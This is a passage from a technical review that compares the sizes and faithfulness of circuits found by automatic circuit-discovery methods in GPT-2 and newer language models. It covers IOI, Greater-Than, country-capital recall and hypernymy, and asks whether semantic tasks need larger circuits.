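The automatic methods allow the strictest comparison, with the same model, unit, kind of ablation and target for each task. Hanna and colleagues selected the smallest circuit they had found for each task with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. In GPT-2 small, the country-capital circuit has 300 edges, or 0.9% of the total. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than have 300 edges for prices and 200 for number sequences. All three circuits come from EAP-IG with KL divergence as the loss.

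The automatic circuit for number sequences has fewer edges than the one for prices, although the hand-built circuit worked better on prices and needed three additional components for sequences. More components don't necessarily mean more edges. The sizes also come in steps of 100, so the true difference could be small.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) present a later table that covers all three main tasks and compares their method with EAP and EAP-IG. They argue that EAP-IG still wastes some of its gradient measurements. When they followed one edge in IOI along the straight line between the clean and corrupted activations, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Measurements there add almost nothing to the edge's score, even if the edge matters.

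EAP-GP replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. It starts at the clean activation and moves at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt:

$$\gamma_{j+1}=\gamma_j-\frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert},\qquad g_j=\nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\lVert G(\gamma_j)-G(z')\rVert^2.$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the activation after *j* steps, $z'$ is the corrupted activation, and *G* is the model's output with the given activation in place. Like EAP-IG, the method then averages the loss gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the change in activation. On IOI, it took 232 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

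The next table gives the faithfulness of circuits that leave out 97.8% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Greater-Than | Capitals | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 96.0% | 57.5% | 47.6% |
| EAP-IG | 100.0% | 91.4% | 66.2% |
| EAP-GP | 99.5% | 91.8% | 73.5% |

The paper's table labels the capitals task "Country-Capital", but the prompts the paper describes contain the capital, and the model has to supply the country. For example, it should complete "Port Vila, the capital of" with "Vanuatu". The numbers are therefore for capital-to-country recall. This probably matters little for a rough comparison, since the circuits for the two directions overlap heavily.

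The paper gives results for circuits of seven sizes, apparently from 200 to 800 edges in steps of 100. These results show the smallest listed circuit that reaches 85%.

| Method | Greater-Than | Capitals | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 300 | more than 800 | more than 800 |
| EAP-IG | 300 | 500 | more than 800 |
| EAP-GP | 200 or fewer | 400 | more than 800 |

Greater-Than needs the fewest edges with every method, but the choice of method affects the number of edges as much as the choice of task does. Country-capital recall needs 400 edges with EAP-GP and more than 800 with EAP, in the same model and on the same prompts.

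The paper gives inconsistent results for Greater-Than at 97.5% sparsity. One table lists 99.8% for EAP-GP and 97.6% for EAP-IG, while another lists 99.0% and 99.5%. The difference changes which method scores higher but is much too small to affect the comparison with the other tasks.

The order is the same in the larger models. Since they have many more edges, shares are easier to compare. The table below gives the smallest listed share of edges at which EAP-GP reaches 85%.

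| Model | Edges in total | Greater-Than | Capitals | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 0.7% or less | 1.3% | more than 2.5% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 231,877 | 0.8% or less | 2.0% | more than 3.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2,235,025 | 1.2% or less | 1.2% | 2.8% |

In GPT-2 XL, Greater-Than and capitals both pass at 1.2%, the smallest size listed for Greater-Than. But at that size, the Greater-Than circuit is 98.7% faithful and the capitals circuit 86.8%. In all three models, with both EAP-IG and EAP-GP, faithfulness is highest for Greater-Than and lowest for IOI at every size the tables list for all three tasks.

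### Does IOI really need the most edges?

The large numbers for IOI may reflect the search method more than the task. When Hanna and colleagues used the logit difference, EAP and EAP-IG did much worse on IOI than exact patching, although switching to KL divergence closed much of the gap. The figure of "more than 800" therefore applies to circuits found with these gradient methods.

The IOI scores also sometimes fall as circuits grow. With EAP, faithfulness fell from 53% at 500 edges to 48% at 700 before it rose again. EAP-GP's score dropped when the circuit grew beyond 800 edges. One likely reason is that the search adds edges that work against the right answer, such as those involving the negative name movers. These edges can lower the circuit's performance even if the model uses them.

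For IOI, a method that finds more of the real circuit doesn't necessarily get a higher score. The evidence that Greater-Than is at the small end of the scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gap between country-capital recall and IOI. Plain EAP doesn't rank those two consistently. In GPT-2 small, it gives IOI the higher faithfulness at four of the seven circuit sizes.

### Counting each position separately

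These edge counts don't distinguish between token positions. An edge in the circuit stays on at every token, even if it is needed at only one. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a graph that treats each position separately and includes edges for attention between positions.

For a 12-token Greater-Than prompt, the size of this graph is easy to calculate. It contains 12 copies of the original 32,491 edges. Each of the 144 heads also has three links for every pair consisting of a position and itself or an earlier position, and there are 78 such pairs:

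$$12\times32{,}491+3\times144\times78=423{,}588.$$

The paper gives the number of edges in the Greater-Than graph as "423,59.0", apparently a misprint for a number close to 423,590. The IOI graph is for the same model and is larger, at roughly 590,000 edges, only because the prompts are longer. One per cent of the graph is about 4,200 edges for Greater-Than and 5,900 for IOI, so comparing circuits by percentage is misleading here too.

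An ordinary circuit is much larger on this scale. A Greater-Than circuit with 300 edges has about 3,600 when each edge is counted at 12 positions. The researchers found that position-aware circuits for Greater-Than match the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They also report much smaller circuits for IOI.

Ignoring positions also makes it harder to find the right edges. If an edge helps at one token and hurts at another, its scores can cancel out, and the search may drop it. Small effects at many tokens can also add up to a higher score than a large effect at a single token. The researchers measured both problems on IOI by ranking the edges with and without the distortion. In each case, about 17% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with about 4% when only the sample of prompts changed.

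These results don't rank the three tasks, because the study didn't include capitals. The study also used a different test, measuring how often the circuit's most likely next token matches the model's, and a circuit can match the token without reproducing the strength of the model's preference. But the results do show that an ordinary edge count overstates the size of a circuit whose parts work at only a few positions, which is true of all three hand-built circuits.

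### Two heads for comparing numbers?

The smallest published component count for any of these tasks comes from *Beyond Patching*, in which Zhang and colleagues trace numeric comparison mainly to two heads of GPT-2 small, 9.1 and 10.7. They use a spectral method to group tasks by gradient structure, then look for components that matter to only one task or family of tasks. The numeric family consists of Greater-Than and its price variant.

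In the same test used for country-capital recall, the two heads raised the logit difference by 0.32 for Greater-Than and 0.40 for prices, far more than random pairs did. A wider set of eight numeric components raised it by 0.51 on both tasks. The nine components that all 12 tasks in the study rely on had a larger effect than either numeric set, raising it by 0.99 for Greater-Than and 0.86 for prices.

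The two heads are not a circuit of size two, because the researchers didn't show that they suffice for the behaviour. The four MLPs that compare the years in the hand-built circuit are also missing from this pair. An MLP that helps with many tasks can be essential to Greater-Than without being specific to it.

Head 10.7 seems unlikely to specialize in numbers, since it is one of the two negative heads in the IOI circuit. The paper's text says the pair has no noticeable effect outside the numeric tasks, but its table gives a significant change of −0.50 on IOI. One would expect a negative effect from a head that suppresses copying. Suppressing copying might also help with Greater-Than, where several heads write the start year into the final position and the start year is always a wrong answer. Head 10.7 could then help with comparing numbers without doing anything specific to numbers.

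The text lists seven components specific to IOI, and the table lists six. Six of the text's seven are also in the hand-built circuit, and the table's set raised the logit difference by 0.67. For capitals, the table lists head 8.11 and a component shared with the task of linking people to countries; the shared component raised the logit difference by 0.59. By this count too, IOI has the most specialised components.

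The count also depends on which tasks the study includes, because a component is no longer specific to one task if another uses it in the same way. Neither IOI nor Colored Objects is grouped with another task in the spectral analysis, although Merullo and colleagues found that their circuits shared 25 of 32 heads in GPT-2 Medium.

### Which orderings hold

The next table lists the measures. In the GPT-2 Medium rows that count parts or weights, "Capitals" means naming a country's capital, while in the EAP-IG and EAP-GP rows it means naming the country a capital belongs to. The spectral row combines both kinds of specific component described above.

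| Measure | Greater-Than | Capitals | IOI | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, GPT-2 small | 7 | – | 26 | IOI |
| Components including uncounted MLPs, GPT-2 small | 18 | – | 38 | IOI |
| Weights of listed parts, GPT-2 small | 20.3 million | – | 5.1 million | Greater-Than |
| Weights including uncounted MLPs, GPT-2 small | 39.7 million | – | 61.7 million | IOI |
| Heads, GPT-2 Medium | 9 | 7 | 29 | IOI |
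| Listed components, GPT-2 Medium | 18 | 16 | 29 | IOI |
| Weights of listed parts, GPT-2 Medium | 77.9 million | 77.3 million | 7.6 million | Greater-Than, barely |
| Edges at 85%, EAP-IG, GPT-2 small | 300 | 500 | more than 800 | IOI |
| Edges at 85%, EAP-GP, GPT-2 small | 200 or fewer | 400 | more than 800 | IOI |
| Share of edges at 85%, EAP-GP, GPT-2 XL | 1.2% or less | 1.2% | 2.8% | IOI |
| Specific components, spectral method | 2 | 2 | 6 or 7 | IOI |

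IOI has the most heads in every row that counts them. It also has the most edges, though that result comes from methods known to do poorly on this task. The only rows in which it isn't the largest count weights and leave out its MLPs, so its rank there depends more on what was counted than on the task.

Neither the Greater-Than circuit nor the country-capital circuit is consistently larger. The Greater-Than circuit has slightly more components in GPT-2 Medium, while the country-capital circuit needs more edges with the gradient methods. Part of the difference in edges could come from the extra edges a circuit gets when its MLPs feed into heads. The 300-edge country-capital circuit is no larger than the circuit for the price version of Greater-Than.

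Country-capital recall is the most semantic of the three tasks, but its circuit is not the largest in any row that includes all three. The largest is usually the circuit for IOI, a task whose answer the model can copy from the prompt. These three tasks therefore give no evidence that semantic tasks tend to need larger circuits.

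## Tasks whose circuits are larger

The main evidence that semantic tasks need larger circuits comes from hypernymy, a task outside the three compared here. A hypernym names the category a word belongs to, as "gems" does for "diamonds". Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete "diamonds, and other" with "gems" is much larger than the circuits for their other tasks.

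### Hypernymy in GPT-2 small

The researchers took words and categories from a published list and used the phrase "and other" because it often comes before a category name in ordinary text. The corrupted prompt has a word from another category, such as "cars", for which the correct answer is "vehicles". Because "gems" and "gemstones" are both correct, they used the probability difference to measure performance.

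Even with this helpful wording, GPT-2 small isn't good at the task. The researchers dropped every prompt on which its probability difference was below 0.1, and the average on the remaining 198 prompts was still only 0.21.

The researchers were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, or about 325 to 650. No hypernymy circuit was faithful even at 1,000 edges, so they extended the search to 2,000, about 6% of the edges. By that size, EAP-IG with KL divergence had found a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's circuit was only about half as faithful. The researchers warn that the EAP-IG circuit may score so high partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. If so, a complete circuit could be larger still.

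The 2,000 edges aren't directly comparable with the 300 for country-capital recall, because the country-capital circuit only had to be 85% faithful. At 85%, the hypernymy circuit should have between 1,000 and 2,000 edges, still more than three times as many. On any task, the last few per cent of faithfulness can require many more edges. In the conventionally trained model that Elimadi tested, IOI needed 4,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 16,000 for 95%, and Greater-Than needed 8,000 for 95%. That model was fine-tuned, so the numbers may not carry over, but they suggest that a ranking of tasks at one target may not hold at another.

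Hanna and colleagues repeated the search in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and the hypernymy circuit was again especially hard to find. They used only 100 prompts per task and left out exact patching, which would have taken too much computation. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the circuit is large only in GPT-2 small.

### Agreement and gender bias

Two other tasks in the same study fit the claim less clearly. One is subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". The corrupted prompt has "key" instead of "keys". A compact circuit would fit the claim because the task is grammatical, and EAP-IG finds faithful circuits with well under 1,000 edges. But EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful until they reach 1,000 edges.

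The failure comes mostly from the way EAP ranks the edges. It selects many heads without selecting any edge that leads into them, so pruning removes these heads. Pruning leaves none of the edges when EAP selects 100 or 200, and 807 when it selects 1,000. EAP also misses the edge from the input embedding to MLP 0, which is essential for high faithfulness on this task. The other methods score that edge highly. Much of the trouble comes from this one missing edge, but anyone who used only EAP would conclude that agreement needs a large circuit.

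Gender bias also seems to contradict the claim, because it is a semantic task with a fairly small circuit. Given "The nurse said that", a biased model gives "she" a higher probability than "he", so the task depends on what the model associates with a profession. The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", or a stereotypically male profession with "woman". On 986 such prompts, EAP and EAP-IG both found circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, and they did worse than exact patching only for circuits of up to 500 edges.

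However, equally faithful circuits can perform very differently, as they did on the three main tasks. The next table repeats that calculation with the baselines for these tasks. A circuit at a tie favours neither the right nor the wrong answers.

| Task | Clean score | Corrupted score | Faithfulness at a tie | Clean score kept at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 | 80% |
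| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 | 70% |
| Capital to country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 | 69% |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 | 30% |

A circuit with no gender bias would score 0.79 on faithfulness. The model's bias about professions is mild, but its bias toward "he" after "The man said that" is strong, so most of the scale measures how far the circuit's output is from that stronger bias. At 0.80, the circuit's logit difference is about 0.06, compared with 0.88 for the full model. Gender bias is therefore a weaker counterexample than its faithfulness score suggests.

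Hypernymy has a stricter test than the other tasks in the table, which may account for some of its extra edges, but probably not all of them. The IOI circuit must keep even more of its clean score, 85%, yet the version found with exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8.

Later work on larger models also suggests that gender tasks need few edges. *GKnow* (2026) looked for circuits that recover at least 80% of performance in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and describes the ones it found as quite small. In those models, 10,000 edges are less than 1% of the total.

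### Running one task's circuit on another

The circuits for capitals and countries work on each other's tasks, and Hanna and colleagues ran the same test on all the other pairs. They divided the borrowed circuit's faithfulness by that of the task's own circuit, so a score of 1 means the two are equally faithful.

The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on naming a country from its capital, but the capital-to-country circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. The two circuits had a component overlap of 0.58, which is the same in both directions and so can't explain the difference.

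Neither circuit performs the other's task well in absolute terms. If the capital-to-country task's own circuit is between 85% and 100% faithful, the hypernymy circuit's relative score of 0.61 on that task corresponds to a logit difference between about −0.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.12 for the full model. The hypernymy circuit therefore removes most of the preference for the wrong country but at best slightly favors the right one. The capital-to-country circuit's score of 0.2 on the hypernymy task corresponds to a probability difference of about −0.02, which is also close to zero.

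The hypernymy circuit's advantage may come mainly from its size. The largest possible circuit, the whole model, is perfectly faithful on every task. Suppose a model uses 300 edges to recall capitals and 700 different ones to name categories. If an imprecise search has to include 2,000 edges to find the right 700, it may also include many of the other 300. The resulting circuit could recall capitals even though the two tasks share no mechanism, while the 300-edge circuit could not name categories.

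If 2,000 edges were picked at random, they would include only about 18 of the 300, so chance alone wouldn't explain a large overlap. But edges that serve many tasks, such as the one from the input to MLP 0, tend to score highly in each search, and a larger circuit can include more of them.

The two tasks could still share part of a mechanism. Both require the model to look up a property of a word, either its category or its location, and Hanna and colleagues think this is why the circuits have so many components in common. Their edge overlap was not especially high, but this measure stays low when one circuit is much larger than the other. Even if all 300 edges of the country-to-capital circuit were inside a hypernymy circuit with 2,000, the overlap would be only 300 / 2,000, or 0.15.

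A larger circuit doesn't necessarily perform other tasks well either. The hypernymy circuit contains many of the parts in the Greater-Than circuits, but it performs their tasks much worse than this overlap suggests. Moderate overlap is generally a poor predictor of how well one circuit performs another's task. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than have a component overlap of 0.64, close to the 0.58 above, and each works well on the other's task.

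A low score may also reflect a badly chosen circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP found a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges on two-person IOI prompts. That circuit scored 0.07 on those prompts, while a circuit found on another version of the task scored 0.42 on them. If a circuit fails even on the prompts used to find it, its failure elsewhere can't show that the model uses a different mechanism.

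### Ten tasks in five larger models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle later compared more tasks in newer models in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and divided ten tasks into two groups.

- **Formal tasks** concern the form of language: subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns ("The heroine went home because" leads to "she"), words such as "ever" that need a negative context, plurals of invented words, and hypernymy.
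- **Functional tasks** use language to reason or recall facts: IOI, Greater-Than, country-capital recall, Entity Tracking (remembering which object is in which box), and Colored Objects.

The researchers put hypernymy in the formal group because they count word meanings as part of knowing a language, and they put facts about the world in the functional group. The grouping therefore allows a comparison between grammar and world knowledge, but it doesn't separate semantic tasks from the rest.

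For each task and model, the circuit is the smallest one found with EAP-IG on 500 prompts that was at least 85% faithful. Averaged over the five models, the agreement circuit has 0.71% of a model's edges and the Colored Objects circuit has 3.00%, about four times as many. The gendered-pronoun and country-capital circuits are also small, while those for hypernymy, IOI and Entity Tracking are large.

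This result repeats the contrast between hypernymy and country-capital recall. It also rules out the explanation that the hypernymy circuit is large because the model learned the task poorly. GPT-2 small was bad at hypernymy, but the five newer models name the right category at least 97% of the time, and their circuits are still large.

Circuits for grammar and knowledge tasks don't differ consistently in size, since country-capital recall is a knowledge task with a small circuit. They hardly differ in overlap either. The median edge overlap is 0.15 between two formal (grammar) circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. If formal tasks used a common network, their circuits should share far more edges.

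The groups differ more in how well their circuits perform each other's tasks. When a circuit was tested on another task, the median score was 0.11 within the formal group and 0.14 within the functional group, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the groups, depending on the direction. These scores are all low, but when the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks ended up in the same group, including hypernymy, despite its large circuit.

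Being large again helped some circuits perform tasks other than their own. The hypernymy and Colored Objects circuits did best, but the Entity Tracking circuit, also large, did not do as well.

Part of every circuit is common to all ten tasks. Every task uses all of a model's MLPs, and nearly all the edges that the circuits share connect one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part the MLP backbone, and report that circuits shrink to half their size or less without it. If the backbone contains only edges common to all ten tasks, that can't be true of the largest circuits. The backbone would be no larger than the agreement circuit, which has 0.71% of the edges, so removing it would leave at least three quarters of the Colored Objects circuit.

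Shared edges also make the circuits for different tasks look more alike in size than their task-specific parts are. If half of the agreement circuit is shared, its task-specific part has about 0.36% of the edges. Removing the same shared edges from the Colored Objects circuit leaves about 2.64%, so the task-specific parts differ by a factor of more than seven, compared with about four for the full circuits.

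### Giving every task the same number of edges

Another approach fixes the circuit size and measures how much performance each circuit recovers. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) took the 2.5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores for each of ten tasks. It found that arithmetic and linguistic circuits overlap little and mostly fail on each other's tasks. Its main results show whether 2.5% of edges is enough for each task, but not how large a circuit each task needs.

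The table gives the faithfulness of eight of these circuits on their own tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B | Gemma 2, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.60 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Writing out "2 * 1 + 3" in words | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Maths word problems | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
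| Hypernymy | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Finding the head word of a phrase | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

For agreement and gendered pronouns, a circuit with 2.5% of the edges scores above 0.85 in every model. For hypernymy, a circuit of that size does so only in the largest Qwen model. The other four models probably need more edges, though a smaller circuit can occasionally score higher than a larger one. Scores above 1, such as 1.60, probably come from leaving out edges that work against the right answer.

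Calculating the value of a short expression and finding the head word of a phrase, which is a question about grammar, each have lower recovery scores than hypernymy in four of the five models. The score for calculating expressions is never above 0.61. So a task can need many edges without depending much on the meanings of words.

Faithfulness scores don't simply follow the difficulty of the task. Llama 3.1 solves only 11% of the word problems, but its circuit for them is 92% faithful. To score well, a circuit only has to reproduce the model's preference between two particular answers, whatever the model's top prediction is.

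Comparing circuits of equal size also helps test whether the hypernymy circuit works on other tasks because it is large. In GPT-2 small, where it was much larger than the others, it was moderately faithful on agreement and gender bias. In the 2026 study, where all circuits have the same number of edges, it scored only 0.20 on gendered pronouns in Llama 3.1 and 0.08 in the largest Qwen model. The gendered-pronoun circuit scored higher on hypernymy, at 0.58 and 0.53, and the asymmetry ran in this direction in all five models. Kisako and colleagues did not include capitals, so they didn't test the original pair, but their results fit the idea that much of the hypernymy circuit's success on other tasks came from its size.

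### Do semantic tasks have larger circuits?

The next table groups the tasks by what they require and by circuit size. The grouping is rough because the studies used different models and faithfulness targets. For the 2026 tasks, "larger" means that 2.5% of the edges was not enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 in most models.

| What the task requires | Smaller circuits | Larger circuits |
|---|---|---|
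| Word meanings, associations and facts | country-capital recall, gender bias | hypernymy |
| Grammar | subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns | finding a head word |
| Keeping track of names or objects in the prompt | | IOI, Colored Objects, Entity Tracking |
| Numbers | Greater-Than | short calculations |

The claim is not supported as a general rule. It depends on the hypernymy task, while country-capital recall has a small circuit in both GPT-2 small and the newer models. The tasks that most consistently have large circuits require the model to keep track of names or objects, and their answers are already in the prompt.

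Good evidence supports the narrower claim that naming a word's category (hypernymy) takes more edges than making a verb agree with its subject or recalling a capital. Hypernymy takes more edges than subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small with every method except EAP, on average across the five models of the 2025 study, and probably in four of the five models of the 2026 study. But hypernymy is a single task, and nobody has shown that other tasks about word meanings also take more edges.

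## What makes a circuit's measured size change

Hanna and colleagues found both the 2,000-edge hypernymy circuit and the 300-edge country-capital circuit with one search method, one kind of ablation and one set of prompts per task. Other researchers made different choices when measuring IOI and Greater-Than circuits, mostly in GPT-2 small, and their results indicate how much each choice can change a circuit's measured size.

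### The faithfulness target

The GPT-2 small whose IOI circuit grew from 4,000 to 16,000 edges was OpenAI's checkpoint, which Elimadi had trained on another billion tokens of web text. It served as the control for models trained on the same text with small, deliberately harmful changes to their token embeddings (adversarial training). Elimadi scored the edges with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness at fixed circuit sizes, each about twice the last. These are the control model's results from 64 edges upwards.

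| Edges | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

IOI needs more edges than Greater-Than at all three of the usual targets, but the ratio varies a lot. Its circuit is about eight times as large at 85% (1,000 edges against 128), sixteen times at 90% and twice at 95%. These ratios are rough, because a circuit listed at 16,000 edges might have met its target with any number above 8,000.

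A small increase in the target can add thousands of edges to the IOI circuit, because the circuit's faithfulness curve has a long, nearly flat stretch. Going from 512 to 1,000 edges adds 0.14 to faithfulness, while the next 7,000 edges together add 0.04, about fifty times less per edge. Many of these later edges probably make small adjustments to an answer that the first thousand mostly determine. Because the search ranks edges by absolute score, it also includes some that work against the right answer, so the later edges' effects partly cancel.

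Adding edges can also lower the score. Greater-Than's score falls from 0.94 to 0.87 between 2,000 and 4,000 edges, so its measured size depends on the rule used to choose it. Elimadi takes the first size that reaches the target, which gives Greater-Than 256 edges for 90%. If the rule were instead to take the smallest size at which that circuit and every larger one in the table reach the target, Greater-Than would need 8,000 edges and IOI 4,000, reversing the order of the two tasks.

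Which of two models has the smaller circuit also depends on the faithfulness target. On IOI, the most robust of Elimadi's adversarially trained models needs 1,000 edges for 70% faithfulness, while the control needs 512. Both need 1,000 for 85%. For 90%, the robust model still needs 1,000 while the control needs 4,000, and for 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000 respectively.

Scoring circuits over a range of sizes, as the 2025 benchmark MIB does, avoids having to choose a single faithfulness target. Elimadi also calculated the area under each faithfulness curve, with circuit size on a logarithmic scale. The control model scored higher, 0.87 to 0.60, although it needs several times as many edges to reach the high targets. An overall score rewards a curve that rises early, even if the model needs many edges to reproduce the behaviour well. The full curve is more informative than either the area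 or the circuit size at which the curve reaches a single target.

### How the search finds the edges

If a search ranks an important edge too low, it has to include many less important edges before reaching that one, which makes the circuit look larger. Hanna and colleagues' IOI results fit this, as exact patching did much better than EAP and EAP-IG.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a wider gap for circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 1,600. On two-name IOI prompts, the circuit from EAP scored 0.07, the one from EAP-IG 0.73 and the one from exact patching 0.94. The researchers warn against comparing these scores directly, because exact patching used 200 prompts and the other methods used 600. But the extra prompts should have helped EAP and EAP-IG, if anything, so they are unlikely to explain their lower scores.

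The same edge scores can also yield different circuits, depending on how edges are selected. In the main experiment, Elimadi kept the edges with the highest scores. With EAP-IG, using a greedy rule like Hanna and colleagues', which keeps the circuit connected, raised the area under the IOI curve by 0.81. For comparison, the control model's total area was 0.87 without this rule.

Elimadi also tried EAP-GP, the method with the smallest circuits in the three-task comparison, and it did much worse than EAP-IG. On IOI, the control model's area under the curve was −0.97 with EAP-GP. No public code existed, so Elimadi wrote a version that uses one shared path for all edges, and says a bug could be responsible. The attempt therefore doesn't refute the published results, but it doesn't independently support the EAP-GP edge counts either.

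Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), search for all the edges together. They mix clean and corrupted inputs by the same rule as Hanna and colleagues, but let $i_e$, the switch for each edge, take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only those two. An edge with a value of 0.3 then carries 30% of its clean activation and 70% of its corrupted one. The researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the edge values, minimising

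$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{circuit})+\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Here *s* is the current sparsity (the share of edges left out) and *t* is the target sparsity, which rises during training. The method keeps adjusting $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to push *s* toward *t*, and at the end it rounds the edge values to 0 or 1. Because all the edge values change together, the gradient for one edge depends on how much of the others is still present. EAP instead scores each edge with the rest of the model intact.

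Edge Pruning's advantage depends on how varied the prompts are. With a single IOI template, it did about as well as ACDC and EAP at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. With 30 templates, it found a circuit with 1.2% of the model's edges (roughly 390) that was as faithful as ACDC's circuit with 3.2% (roughly 1,040). The next table compares circuits with about 3.4% of the edges on the 30-template task. A lower KL divergence means the circuit's output is closer to the model's.

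| Method | KL, 200 prompts | KL, 400 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | not run | 18,783 s |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 | 21 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2,756 s |

Bhaskar and colleagues give a divergence of 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random, so the ACDC and EAP circuits are poor at this size. EAP doesn't improve with 500 times as many prompts, which suggests that its problem is the approximation, not a shortage of data.

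Edge Pruning also found clearly more faithful circuits for Greater-Than, especially at small sizes. The earlier gradient methods therefore probably overstate the size of both circuits, but we can't tell from these results by how much on a common scale. The study didn't test country-capital recall, so we don't yet know whether the three tasks would rank in the same order with Edge Pruning.

Search methods are hard to check on GPT-2 because nobody knows the true smallest circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers, each compiled from a short program using a tool called Tracr, so they knew the correct circuits in advance. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. These models have only two or three layers, but a method that failed on them would be hard to trust on GPT-2. The researchers also tested circuits on separate prompts, whereas earlier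 studies had usually tested them on the same prompts used to find them.

### What replaces the rest of the model

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, search without corrupted prompts. They mix noise into each activation $h_i$:

$$\hat h_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i.$$

The noise $\epsilon_i$ has the same mean and variance as the activation on a batch of prompts. Training adjusts the weights $\lambda_i$ to keep the output close to the original model's while letting as little information through as possible. Parts that keep a high weight form the circuit. For edges, each connection has its own weight.

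When circuits were measured in edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Even its very small Greater-Than circuits kept a probability difference above 50%. When circuits were measured in attention heads instead, IBCircuit did about as well as ACDC on Greater-Than with more than 70 heads, but worse with few. Bian and colleagues suspect that Greater-Than is harder for their method because it has many right answers.

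These researchers still used corrupted prompts to test the finished circuits, and that test can change the result. For example, IOI scores in GPT-2 small vary with the kind of ablation. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues traced one such effect through the hand-built circuit.

The indirect object identification circuit was also tested on prompts in which both names occur twice. In these prompts, a short statement that Mary was happy comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Another version uses "Mary" three times.

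| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does far better than the model because the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model, some of the heads that detect repeated names respond to both "Mary" and "John", and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between them. In the circuit, the detection heads receive real input only at the second "John", since that was the only path that mattered on ordinary IOI prompts. Their input at the second "Mary" is replaced by an average, so the circuit detects only "John" as a repeat and steers the name movers away from it.

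Nainani and colleagues repaired the circuit by restoring the paths from the extra occurrences of "Mary". This added 10 edges for the first variant and 20 for the second to the 110 they count in the original circuit. The ratios then fell to 0.77 and 0.79. A score well above 1 is a sign that the ablation may be helping the circuit.

The choice of corrupted prompt changes what a given score means. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted IOI prompts, with their third name, leave the model almost neutral. Elimadi swaps the two names, so the corrupted prompt calls for "John". If the model prefers "John" there as strongly as it prefers "Mary" on the clean prompt, then *b′* = −*b*, and the formula for faithfulness *F* gives a circuit score of

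$$m=(2F-1)\,b.$$

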